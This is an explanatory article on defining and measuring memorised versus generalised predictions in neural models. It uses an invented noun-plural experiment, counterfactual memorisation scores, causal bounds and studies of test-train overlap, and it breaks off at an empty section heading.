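# Memorised and generalised predictions in neural models: definitions and tests with mixed-effects logistic regression

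## Training items, held-out items and what a correct answer can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. A training procedure starts with random parameters, runs the network on examples with known answers, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to those answers. Afterwards someone tests the network, usually by counting how many questions it answers correctly.

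That count includes two kinds of correct answer. A network may answer a question correctly because that exact question was in its training data, which is usually called memorisation, or because of what it learned from other questions, which is usually called generalisation. Telling the two apart requires careful test design and some statistical analysis.

### Items, training runs and an invented example

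An item is one test question with a correct answer, such as "What is the plural of *lamp*?". A training run is one execution of a training procedure, and the term also refers to the resulting model. Each run has its own training data, so the same item can be seen in one run and held out in another. An item is a seen item for a run if it is in that run's training data, and a held-out item otherwise. A run's held-out items form its held-out set.

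In an invented example, a researcher has 200 English nouns and trains 20 models. For each model, a computer draws 100 of the nouns at random, and the model trains on those nouns and their plurals. Each model then predicts the plurals of all 200 nouns, which gives 2,000 answers on seen nouns and 2,000 on held-out nouns across the 20 models. The models get 1,900 answers right on seen nouns (95%) and 1,400 on held-out nouns (70%).

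### Why two runs can answer the same item differently

The 20 runs differ in their nouns, but they would not all give the same answers even if they shared them. Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, the random seed, and a training run uses many such numbers. When van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the same language models repeatedly, the seed controlled the starting values of the parameters and the way the training text fell into batches. Every adjustment in training depends on where the parameters already stand, so a small early difference carries over into all the later steps. (Some older statistical methods reach practically the same result whatever the seed, according to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025).)

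The seed can have a large effect on a single item. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. The models averaged 94.42% on the test images, but only 36.2% of the runs labelled one particular image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. For such an image, the training procedure has some probability of producing a model that answers correctly, and each run is one draw, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether "the model" can classify it. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) calls this probability *instance accuracy* and estimates it by pretraining ten language models from different seeds, then fine-tuning each one in five separate runs.

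Most of this luck cancels out in the total. Jordan split the test images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02%. Van der Wal's group had ten runs at each of five model sizes. Overall accuracy was mostly consistent, with two outliers among the fifty runs, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two models always give the same answer, and it settled at about 0.5. Averages also held steady in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which compared three seeds on tests of grammar. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.020.

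Models trained with different random seeds are likely to differ in their predictions of nouns. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that such models give to each possible next word or piece of a word. The models differed more on rare words than on frequent ones, and more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like *the* or *of*. On rare words, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start.

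Some of the apparent disagreement between training runs comes from random sampling. Language models often choose words at random, weighted by probability, so one model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used 32 sampled answers to sort problems by difficulty. Two sortings from the same model had an overlap of 0.798, where 1 would mean identical lists, and sortings from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751. The disagreement within one model was therefore about four fifths as large as the disagreement between separately trained models. An evaluator can avoid most of this sampling variation by taking each model's most probable answer.

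### One regular noun and one irregular noun

Suppose that one of the 20 invented runs had both *lamp* and *ox* in its training data, and that it correctly gives *lamps* and *oxen*. The run may have stored the pair *lamp*–*lamps*, or it may have learned from its other 99 nouns that English plurals usually add *-s*, in which case it would have produced *lamps* without ever training on *lamp*. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. The source of *oxen* is much less doubtful, because hardly anything in the other nouns points to that form, and a run without *ox* in its training data would most likely produce *oxes*. The run therefore very probably got *oxen* right because of exposure, meaning the presence of the item in its training data.

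Whether a plural is regular is not enough to tell us whether a correct answer was generalised or memorised. Linguists have debated a similar question for decades. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, recount the dispute over the English past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed in 1986 that one neural network could handle both regular and irregular verbs with no explicit rules, and Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that speakers apply a rule to the regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones. Even on Pinker and Prince's view, irregular patterns sometimes spread by analogy, so a run that trained on *man*–*men* might well produce *women* for a held-out *woman*.

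A correct answer on a regular word can also come from memory. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Berko pointed out that a child who says *witches* may have memorised the word. She therefore showed children of about four to seven pictures of invented creatures and objects with made-up names, such as *wug*, and asked for the plural. For the real word *glass*, 91% of the children gave *glasses*. For *tass*, an invented word patterned on *glass*, only 36% gave *tasses*, and the usual wrong answer was to leave the word unchanged. Many of these children therefore knew the correct plural of a regular noun without having a working rule that would produce it.

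An invented word removes the ambiguity, since nobody can have memorised the plural of *wug* before the test. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They changed the first consonant of real nouns to make new ones such as *bocket* and *rospital*, then tested six models and 160 people on 30 of these words in each of four languages. BERT, an older model, failed almost everywhere. The other five did about as well as the people overall, so such models can clearly form plurals for new words.

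A model that gives *bockets* as the plural of *bocket* may still have memorised *pockets*. Invented nouns also have no established plural, so researchers have to decide which answers are correct. Berko accepted both *heafs* and *heaves* for *heaf* because adults gave both, whereas Pantelidou's team marked *sungi* as a wrong plural of *sungus*. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving real nouns out of some training runs, because these nouns have established plurals and each one can be tested in models trained with and without it.

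High accuracy is hard to interpret without held-out items. Corkery and colleagues trained ten networks on 4,253 English verbs, varying only the seed, and on average the networks gave the correct past tense for 99.86% of the regular verbs and 92.98% of the irregular ones. All of these verbs were in the training data, so the figures show that the networks had learned their training set, but not how they would handle new verbs. On invented verbs, the runs mostly gave the highest probability to the same past tense. But the correlation between the probabilities they gave to regular forms and human choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across twenty runs on two training sets.

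A network can both memorise and generalise. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes networks that learn the common structure in their data and also store the exceptions. Storing an exception can even protect the rule, because a network that memorises *oxen* as a special case doesn't have to distort how it forms the plurals of *fox* and *box*.

### A test score as a forecast

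People usually read a test score as a forecast. If a model gets 95% on the test, they expect it to get about 95% of next month's cases right too. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, treat accurate prediction on new data as central to generalisation in statistical AI. They explain that an independent test set gives an unbiased estimate of that ability, while error on the training items systematically underestimates error on new data.

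In the invented example, 70% is the better forecast of accuracy on a user's unfamiliar nouns, provided they resemble the 200 in the study. Quoting 95% overstates the expected accuracy by 25 percentage points. A user with a list of Latin medical terms should expect a different figure.

Outsiders often do not know which items were in a commercial model's training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan's finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks (standard public tests) from before its release and much worse on later ones. They attribute this to contamination, the presence of test items in training data. This is plausible, but newer benchmarks may also be harder, and simply comparing results on old and new benchmarks cannot separate the two explanations.

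This does not make memorisation a fault. As Ilievski and colleagues note, a model ought to memorise that Paris is the capital of France, since no rule would produce it. The same is true of *oxen*. The 95% is the right figure to quote if a user will only ask about nouns in the training data, but it would be a mistake to use it to forecast performance on other nouns.

### Odds, log-odds and logistic regression

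The gap between 95% and 70% can also take another form, which the statistical test needs. The two percentages estimate probabilities, 0.95 and 0.70. The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the invented data:

| | Correct | Wrong | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
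| Seen nouns | 1,900 | 100 | 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| Held-out nouns | 1,400 | 600 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |

Odds of 19 mean nineteen correct answers for every wrong one. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are positive for probabilities above 0.5 and negative for those below it, and they are symmetric around that point, so a probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94 and a probability of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94.

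We take the logarithm to get a scale with no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.25 to a probability of 0.70 gives 0.95, but adding it again gives 1.20, which is not a valid probability. Log-odds can go up or down by any amount and still correspond to a probability between 0 and 1.

Logistic regression builds on this. It relates a yes-or-no outcome, here a correct or a wrong answer, to one or more factors that might influence it, and it does so by adding up their contributions on the log-odds scale. With exposure as the only factor, the equation is

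log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × exposure

where exposure is 1 for a seen item and 0 for a held-out one. A computer finds the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the observed answers most probable. For the invented data b₀ is 0.85, the log-odds on held-out nouns, and b₁ is 2.10, the step up to the log-odds on seen nouns (2.944 less 0.847, before rounding). To turn b₁ back into odds, raise the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power 2.10. The result is roughly 8, so the odds of a correct answer are about eight times as high on seen nouns as on held-out ones.

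How much a log-odds coefficient changes a probability depends on the starting probability, as the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* explains. A coefficient of 2.10 raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.95 and a probability of 0.50 to 0.89. Papers often report results in log-odds. In the study by Pantelidou and colleagues, the difference between people and models on the English nouns, leaving out BERT, was −1.95 in log-odds, so the people's odds of a correct plural were about one seventh of the models'.

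The figure of 2.10 describes only the 4,000 answers that 20 runs gave for 200 nouns. Some nouns are harder than others, many individual answers depend on the seed, and a run may happen to train on the easier nouns. An evaluator therefore has to test whether correct answers depended on the items having been in the training data, and estimate how much of the gap between seen and held-out items could be due to chance differences among the nouns and runs.

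## When a correct prediction counts as memorised or generalised

The quickest way to sort correct answers is by exposure alone. A correct answer counts as memorised if the item was seen and as generalised if it was held out. In the invented example, this gives 1,900 memorised answers and 1,400 generalised ones.

This method works well enough for held-out nouns. A run can't have memorised the plural of a noun it never trained on, so a correct answer must come from what it learned about other nouns, or from luck. The method goes badly wrong on seen nouns. Each run trained on a random half of the nouns, so the seen nouns should be about as easy as the held-out ones, and the runs would presumably have got about 70% of the seen nouns right without training on them. That is about 1,400 of the 1,900 answers that the method attributes to memory.

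### Comparing runs with and without the item

For a seen item, what matters is how the training procedure would have done without it. *Lamps* is a generalised prediction if the procedure would also have produced it with *lamp* left out, and a memorised prediction if it would not. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a formula:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without item i]

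Here A is the training procedure, S is the training data and h is the resulting model. Item i consists of a question xᵢ and its answer yᵢ. The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, mainly the seed. If the model outputs *oxen* in 95% of training runs that include *ox* and 5% of runs that omit it, the score for *ox* is 0.90. Feldman called this label memorisation because the answers were labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* credits Feldman with the first formal definition of memorisation and still uses it.

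The score is a matter of degree, and any cut-off is a convention. Feldman suggested calling a label memorised when the score exceeds some constant "such as 0.5". Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used 0.3 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and about 32% of the training images reached it. Suppose a model gets a noun's plural right in all the runs that trained on it and in 60% of the others. The noun's score is 0.4, so it counts as memorised with a cut-off of 0.3 but not with 0.5. Either label hides the fact that, in the runs that trained on the noun, about 40% of the correct answers needed that training and the rest did not.

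An item with a high score can still help a model learn other things. When Feldman and Zhang removed the high-scoring images from the training data, accuracy on new images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The high-scoring images included both mislabelled and unusual pictures. A model that has memorised one unusual picture can recognise another like it, just as training on *men* can help a run get *women* right.

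Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the formula to models that predict text. A document has no single label, so they replaced the probability of a correct label with a general measure of performance, M:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) when S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x) when S does not contain x]

E is the expected value, the average over many training runs, and the difference in expected performance is the item's counterfactual memorisation. For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. If M is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives a difference between two probabilities, as Feldman's does. Feldman removed one item from a fixed dataset, whereas here S is a random subset of a larger collection, so the other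 items also vary from run to run. The invented noun experiment follows this second design, so the same 20 models can be used for all 200 nouns.

The score depends on what else is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing one copy of a text that appears in many documents barely affects how well a model predicts it. Suppose the noun list contained both *woman* and *policewoman*. A run without *woman* could still get *women* right by copying the ending of *policewomen*, so *woman* would get a low score even though the run relied on having stored that irregular ending. Testing whether models can produce *-women* without ever training on it requires holding out both nouns together.

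### Why the difference is not enough

Suppose that for each of three nouns, 10 of the invented runs trained on it and 10 did not. The counts of correct answers are invented too:

| Noun | Correct in runs that trained on it | Correct in runs that did not | Difference | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lamp* | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | generalised |
| *ox* | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | memorised |
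| *genus* | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | not learned |

*Lamp* and *genus* have the same score for opposite reasons. The runs hardly needed to train on *lamp*, whereas training on *genus* hardly helped them, and most gave something like *genuses* anyway. A researcher who kept only the differences would record low memorisation for both and might well conclude that the models generalise to both. At least one of the two accuracies has to be reported next to the difference. (With ten runs on each side, a difference of one correct answer could also be luck.)

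This matters less when models learn their training data almost perfectly. Accuracy on seen items is then close to 1, so the score is roughly 1 minus the accuracy on held-out items, as Feldman and Zhang note, and a low score implies good generalisation. Models of large text collections do not learn their training data this well. Zhang's models predicted on average between 44% and 66% of tokens correctly on the documents they had trained on, depending on the collection.

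Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at both quantities. They used three collections of news, general web pages and Wikipedia articles, each with about two million documents, and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. They plotted each document's memorisation score against its "simplicity", which is the accuracy on that document of models that trained on it plus the accuracy of models that did not. Documents of intermediate simplicity had the highest memorisation scores. An announcement entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, a pork soup recipe 0.58, and a news report about a suspended student 0.28. Two notices about stock options, built from one template with a different company and different figures, scored only about 0.036 each, because any model that had trained on other notices from the template could predict most of the text. The hardest documents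 also had low scores, because even models that trained on them couldn't predict them well. Many of these documents were badly formatted or contained foreign languages.

Part of that pattern follows from arithmetic. The simplicity of the three nouns is 1.9 for *lamp*, 1.1 for *ox* and 0.3 for *genus*. Two accuracies that add up to 1.9 can't differ by more than 0.1, because neither can exceed 1, and two that add up to 0.3 can't differ by more than 0.3, because neither can be negative. Only a sum of 1 allows a difference of 1. So if any documents were strongly memorised, they had to lie in the middle of the simplicity range. Zhang's group discovered which documents lie there and how high their scores go.

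Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, replaced the single score with a map. They used translations from English into five languages, with one million sentence pairs for each language, and trained 40 models on random halves of the data. Each sentence pair is a point on the map. Its horizontal position is the average probability of the translation under models trained on that pair, and its vertical position is the average under models not trained on it. Counterfactual memorisation is the horizontal value minus the vertical one, so it is zero on the diagonal and grows towards the bottom right corner. On such a map, *lamp* would be near the top right corner, *ox* near the bottom right and *genus* near the bottom left.

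Some of their English–Dutch pairs, with the difference worked out from the two values:

| English sentence | Dutch translation | Trained on | Not trained on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values." | nearly word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change." | leaves out the adventure | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
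| "I don't know how she did it, but she did it." | a loose paraphrase | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The Alaska sentence is the closest to *ox*, because a model can predict that the translator skipped the adventure only by learning this particular translation. The paraphrase is closer to *genus*. Few pairs had a very high difference. The positions seem reliable, since scores from the first 20 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20.

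The same English sentence could be easy or hard for models depending on its translation. "Kenneth, what are you doing here?" was easy with a full Spanish translation, but the French version omitted the name, and models could only produce it if they had trained on it. "She's not a child anymore" was also easy in Spanish, but its supposed German translation meant "You spoiled the child, Matthew", and models mostly failed to learn it even with training. Whether an item needs memorising therefore depends on how well the rest of the data predicts its answer, which is also why *ox* is hard and *fox* is not.

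### How many correct answers depended on exposure

We can't directly count the memorised predictions among the 1,900 correct answers on seen nouns, even with scores for single nouns, because each run either trained on a noun or didn't, and we see only one of its two possible answers. But the two accuracies, 0.95 and 0.70, narrow the number down considerably.

Imagine training every run twice for each noun, with the same seed, once with that noun in the data and once without it. Each combination of run and noun would belong in one of four cells, and the letters stand for the proportion in each:

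| | Right without the noun | Wrong without the noun |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the noun** | a | b |
| **Wrong with the noun** | c | d |

Cell b holds the memorised predictions and cell a the generalised ones. The accuracy on seen nouns gives a + b = 0.95. Because the computer assigned nouns at random, the accuracy on held-out nouns is a fair estimate of how often the runs would have been right if the noun had been held out, so a + c = 0.70. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.25 + c.

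The share of cases in which training on a noun would turn a right answer into a wrong one, c, is still unknown. Only 5% of answers on seen nouns were wrong, so c is between 0 and 0.05, and b is between 0.25 and 0.30. Answers that depended on exposure therefore make up between 0.25/0.95 and 0.30/0.95 of the correct answers on seen nouns, or 26% to 32%. In the invented example, that is about 500 to 600 of the 1,900 correct answers, and the other 1,300 to 1,400 did not depend on exposure.

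Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without exposure to some hazard. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this quantity the probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. The paper proves that the bounds above are the narrowest that the two accuracies allow without further assumptions. It also mentions that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, since the exposure then caused more than half of the cases. In the invented runs, training on a noun multiplied the chance of a correct answer by only 1.36, so a randomly chosen correct answer on a seen noun was more likely generalised than memorised. For *ox* the chance rose tenfold, and nine in ten of the correct answers were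 memorised.

If exposure never turns a right answer wrong, c is 0 and the share is exactly 26%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Though plausible for nouns, it could fail if the training data contain the wrong plural. Adding one noun also slightly changes every later training step, which could be enough to turn a right answer wrong where the answer already varies from seed to seed. Feldman remarks that the memorisation score is typically not negative, but the score is an average over runs, and an average can rise while a few runs get worse.

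Calculating the memorised share noun by noun can give a narrower range. Together, the three nouns above have 22 correct answers out of 30 in runs that trained on them and 11 out of 30 in runs that did not. If we treat each noun's counts as exact probabilities, the totals alone put the memorised share between 11/22 and 19/22, or 50% to 86%. Taken separately, *lamp* contributes exactly 1 memorised answer and *ox* exactly 9, because every run that trained on either noun got it right, so c must be 0. *Genus* contributes 1 or 2. The total is therefore 11 or 12 of 22, or 50% to 55%. We still cannot tell which run produced *lamps* only because it had trained on *lamp*.

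### Definitions that avoid retraining or use another baseline

Training 20 small models on noun plurals takes little compute, but retraining a large commercial language model with and without each document would take far too much. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions they can apply to a finished model. The most common is verbatim extraction, which tests whether a model given the beginning of a training document continues it word for word.

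This raises the same problem as the 1,900 answers, because a model may be able to continue a text it never trained on. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. They took 10,000 strings that the language model Pythia had supposedly memorised and tested them on OLMo, a model trained on a different dataset. OLMo completed 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy. Some were lists of consecutive dates, which anyone could continue. Others were standard software licences, which are less clear cases because OLMo may have had the same licences in its own training data.

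Removing the text from the training data is a more direct test. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models still produced about 40% of the sequences word for word after exact filters had removed them from the data. With approximate filters, which also catch inexact copies, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the completions that remained after exact filtering therefore probably relied on near-copies, much as a run can get *women* from *policewomen*. These completions don't depend on the exact text, but they are weak evidence of a general rule.

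Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper correction. They split a training text into a beginning p and a continuation s, and count it as prior-aware memorised only if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s, and P(s) is the average probability of s after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. The researcher sets the thresholds m and n. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder. The name would then also be fairly probable after many other beginnings, so the ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) would be low and the text would fail the second condition. Among real examples, a text ending in the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski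 had a ratio of 3.0, while one about "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods labelled as memorised failed this test. This range depends on n, which they set for each model using texts that are easy to predict. About 40% failed even in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data. To see whether their ratio tracks counterfactual memorisation, they chose 50 pairs of beginnings and continuations from Wikipedia text and retrained a small model without each one. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, so a linear relationship accounts for about half of the variation. They recommend the ratio for ranking texts rather than as a substitute for the counterfactual score.

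Prior-aware memorisation has another weakness that would make it unsuitable for the noun test. Its ratio detects answers that are common everywhere, but an answer can follow from a general rule and still be rare. If a run always gives the right plural, *lamps* is nearly certain after *lamp* and nearly impossible after the other 199 nouns, so its ratio is about 200, and so is the ratio for *oxen*. The ratio therefore can't separate the regular noun from the irregular one, although the counterfactual scores of 0.1 and 0.9 do so easily. A text that fails the prior-aware test is probably just common, but passing is weak evidence that the model needed to train on that text.

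Ghosh and colleagues kept the comparison between training with and without the item but changed the baseline. They argue from an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can predict much of the next word from knowing the language, so less of that speaker's recall is memorisation. By analogy, they compare a model with the best that training could do without the text:

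contextual memorisation = (L_best − L_with) / L_best

L_with is the model's loss on the text, a measure of error that gets smaller as the text becomes more probable to the model. L_best is the lowest loss on the same text at any stage of training without it. The contextual score is 0 until L_with drops below L_best. Counterfactual memorisation, as Ghosh's group computes it, replaces L_best with the loss at the same stage of training without the text. They prove that the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual one.

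The two scores differ when models train for so long that they get worse at new items. If accuracy on held-out nouns had peaked at 75% halfway through training and then fallen to 70%, a comparison with the peak would give a gap of 20 points instead of 25. The other 5 points come from worse generalisation, not better memory for the seen nouns. This probably affected the scores of Zhang and colleagues, who trained for 60 passes through the data although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. The same-stage comparison is still the one to use for testing whether a particular model's answer depended on exposure. The contextual score also requires as much retraining as the same-stage comparison, plus a record of the whole training process.

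In an artificial language, unlike in English, researchers can calculate exactly what probability a sentence would get from a model that had learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular sentence. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language with 60 words and two million possible sentences, so this baseline is one in two million. Any higher probability for the training sentences must come from memorisation. Early in training, the probabilities of training sentences and held-out sentences rose together to about the baseline. In the two larger models, the probabilities of training sentences then rose above it, while those of held-out sentences fell back below it. The smallest model stayed near the baseline on both.

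*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) defines distributional memorisation for a whole task instead of a single item. The paper counts how often related phrases from a question and its answer occur together in the training data, converts these counts to probabilities, and measures their rank correlation with the model's probabilities. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that have higher probabilities based on the counts. The correlation exceeded 0.35 for trivia questions and was not statistically significant for translation. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a variant based on the longest matching stretch of text in the data.

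These correlations support a rough contrast between recalling facts and translating, but they can't show whether a single correct answer was memorised or generalised. They also don't establish the cause, because more examples of a phrase give a model more to memorise and more to generalise from. Wang and Antoniades's group acknowledges this problem with its own finding that accuracy rises with the counts.

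### When a model does both

Some researchers doubt that memorised and generalised predictions are separate inside a model, because a stored plural and a general tendency to add *-s* may both contribute to the same answer. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in large language models, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) concede that there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found good evidence of a mixture of memorisation and generalisation. They trained small language models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, of which 5% had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). No rule of addition gives 7143, so a model can only produce it by memorising it. By the end of training, the models reproduced almost all the wrong answers they had trained on and got almost all new sums right.

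Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of the answer, which largely determines the rest. Partway through training, the models gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, even though the training data gave a wrong one every time. The models switched to the memorised digits only later. Du and colleagues then took a fully trained model and translated the activity after each of its four layers into the answer it would have given at that point. On the mislabelled sums, the next-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the model was still working out the correct sum and then replacing it.

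Recalling memorised answers also relied on the general computation. In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires working out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then finding Drew's crush. Some of the training answers were again wrong. When the researchers erased the information about Drew from the models' internal activity, the models also became much worse at giving the memorised wrong answers, although the effect was smaller than on questions they had to reason through. If the models had only stored each wrong answer with its question, they could have recalled it without identifying Drew.

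This rules out the idea that these models send each question either to a memory store or to a set of rules. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the result may not hold for others. Memorising an answer that contradicts a rule may also work differently from memorising *oxen*, where the only competing evidence is the general pattern of adding *-s*.

Examining a model's internals doesn't yet provide a better definition either. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, gave wrong labels to 15% of the training examples in twelve text classification tasks and tried to find the layers responsible for memorising them. Changing one layer rarely undid much of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe most closely, fully undoing it required changing seven to ten of the twelve layers. The important layers differed between tasks, and the four methods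 for finding them did not always identify the same ones.

The counterfactual definition still applies here because it concerns what an answer depends on, not where the model stores it. The wrong answer 7143 is memorised even if the model computed 5485 along the way, because a model that had never trained on that answer would almost certainly not have given it. Calling *lamps* generalised means only that the procedure would have got the plural right without training on that noun. The run may also have stored *lamp*–*lamps*, and it may have got the plural by analogy with *camps* or *ramps* rather than by using a rule.

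## What aggregate accuracy hides

Test results usually come as a single number, the accuracy over all items. In the invented noun example, accuracy is 82.5% (3,300 correct answers out of 4,000). This figure hides the gap between the seen nouns (95%) and the held-out nouns (70%), and those two averages also leave out much about the individual nouns.

### One score for seen and held-out items

An overall accuracy is a weighted average:

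overall accuracy = s × accuracy on seen items + (1 − s) × accuracy on held-out items

where s is the share of test items that the model trained on. Two invented models take a test on which s is 60%:

| | Seen items | Held-out items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.80 |

Model B's score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.80. Model A is the better choice for answering new questions, but readers can't tell this from the overall scores. Even a reader who knows that 60% of the items were seen can only work out that a model that scores 0.80 overall has a held-out accuracy between 0.50 and 1.

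The ranking of the two models also depends on the share of test items that were seen in training. Model B would score 0.875 and beat model A if 80% of the items were seen, but it would score 0.725 and lose if 40% were. In the noun example, if each run had trained on 180 of the 200 nouns and accuracy had stayed at 95% on trained nouns and 70% on the rest, the overall score would have risen from 82.5% to 92.5%.

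Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found a real mixture of this kind in three popular collections of factual questions. None had exact duplicates between the training and test questions. But when annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each collection with similar training questions, between 27.5% and 33.6% turned out to have a paraphrase in the training data. The language model T5-11B scored 36.6% on one of these collections, Natural Questions. It got 77.2% of the paraphrased questions right, 22.2% of the new questions whose answers occurred somewhere in the training data, and 9.4% of the new questions with new answers. Since 32.5% of the test questions were paraphrases, they contributed about 25 of the 36.6 points. (Questions that many people ask may also be easier, so memory need not explain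 the whole difference.)

Lewis and colleagues also tested a program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. It scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, while BART, a smaller neural model, scored 26.5%. When neither the question nor its answer appeared in the training data, BART got only 0.8% right, hardly better than the lookup program, which cannot produce new answers.

Splitting a score like this requires knowing what was in the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked 30 language models and found this information for only nine. Developers had released the training data for four of these and published their own overlap statistics for the other five.

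### One gap, different patterns across items

Reporting the two accuracies separately solves the mixing problem, but each is still an average over items. Very different behaviour can produce the same 95% on seen nouns and 70% on held-out nouns. All 200 invented nouns might be equally hard, so that a run has a 95% chance of getting each one right if it trained on it and a 70% chance if it didn't. Or the runs might always get 140 nouns right, get another 50 right only when they trained on them, and never get the last 10 right. Accuracy is then 190/200 (95%) on seen nouns and 140/200 (70%) on held-out nouns.

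In the 140/50/10 case, a user can rely completely on the answers for 140 nouns, and a researcher knows which 50 to add to the training data. All 500 memorised answers belong to those 50 nouns. If all the nouns gain equally, a user can't rely completely on the answers for any noun, and a researcher has no reason to prioritise particular nouns. Between 26% and 32% of the correct answers on every seen noun then depend on exposure.

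Counting correct answers noun by noun easily separates the two cases. Suppose that each noun is missing from the training data of exactly 10 runs and that these runs succeed or fail independently. The expected counts are:

| Held-out runs that got the noun right | Nouns, if all gain equally | Nouns, in the 140/50/10 case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | about 6 | 140 |
| 5 to 9 of 10 | about 185 | 0 |
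| 1 to 4 of 10 | about 9 | 0 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 60 |

Real items probably fall between these extremes, like the translation pairs that Dankers and colleagues mapped.

An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded test questions without changing their meaning and gave both versions to 13 language models, with random sampling switched off. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions got a different result. GPT-3.5, an older model, got 80.6% of a set of school mathematics problems right in their original wording, and 82.1% when scored on its most common answer across the rewordings. The answer changed on 12.7% of the problems, so the 1.5-point difference hid many changes in both directions. Exposure effects could cancel out in the same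 way. If training on a noun raised accuracy by 20 points for half the nouns and lowered it by 20 points for the other half, the seen-minus-held-out gap would be zero.

Faghih and colleagues recommend two extra figures, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one. An evaluator can calculate the same figures across training runs. With equal gains, only about 3% of the nouns would be right in all ten held-out runs, but almost all would be right in at least one. In the 140/50/10 case, both figures would be 70%.

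### Held-out items with close relatives in the training data

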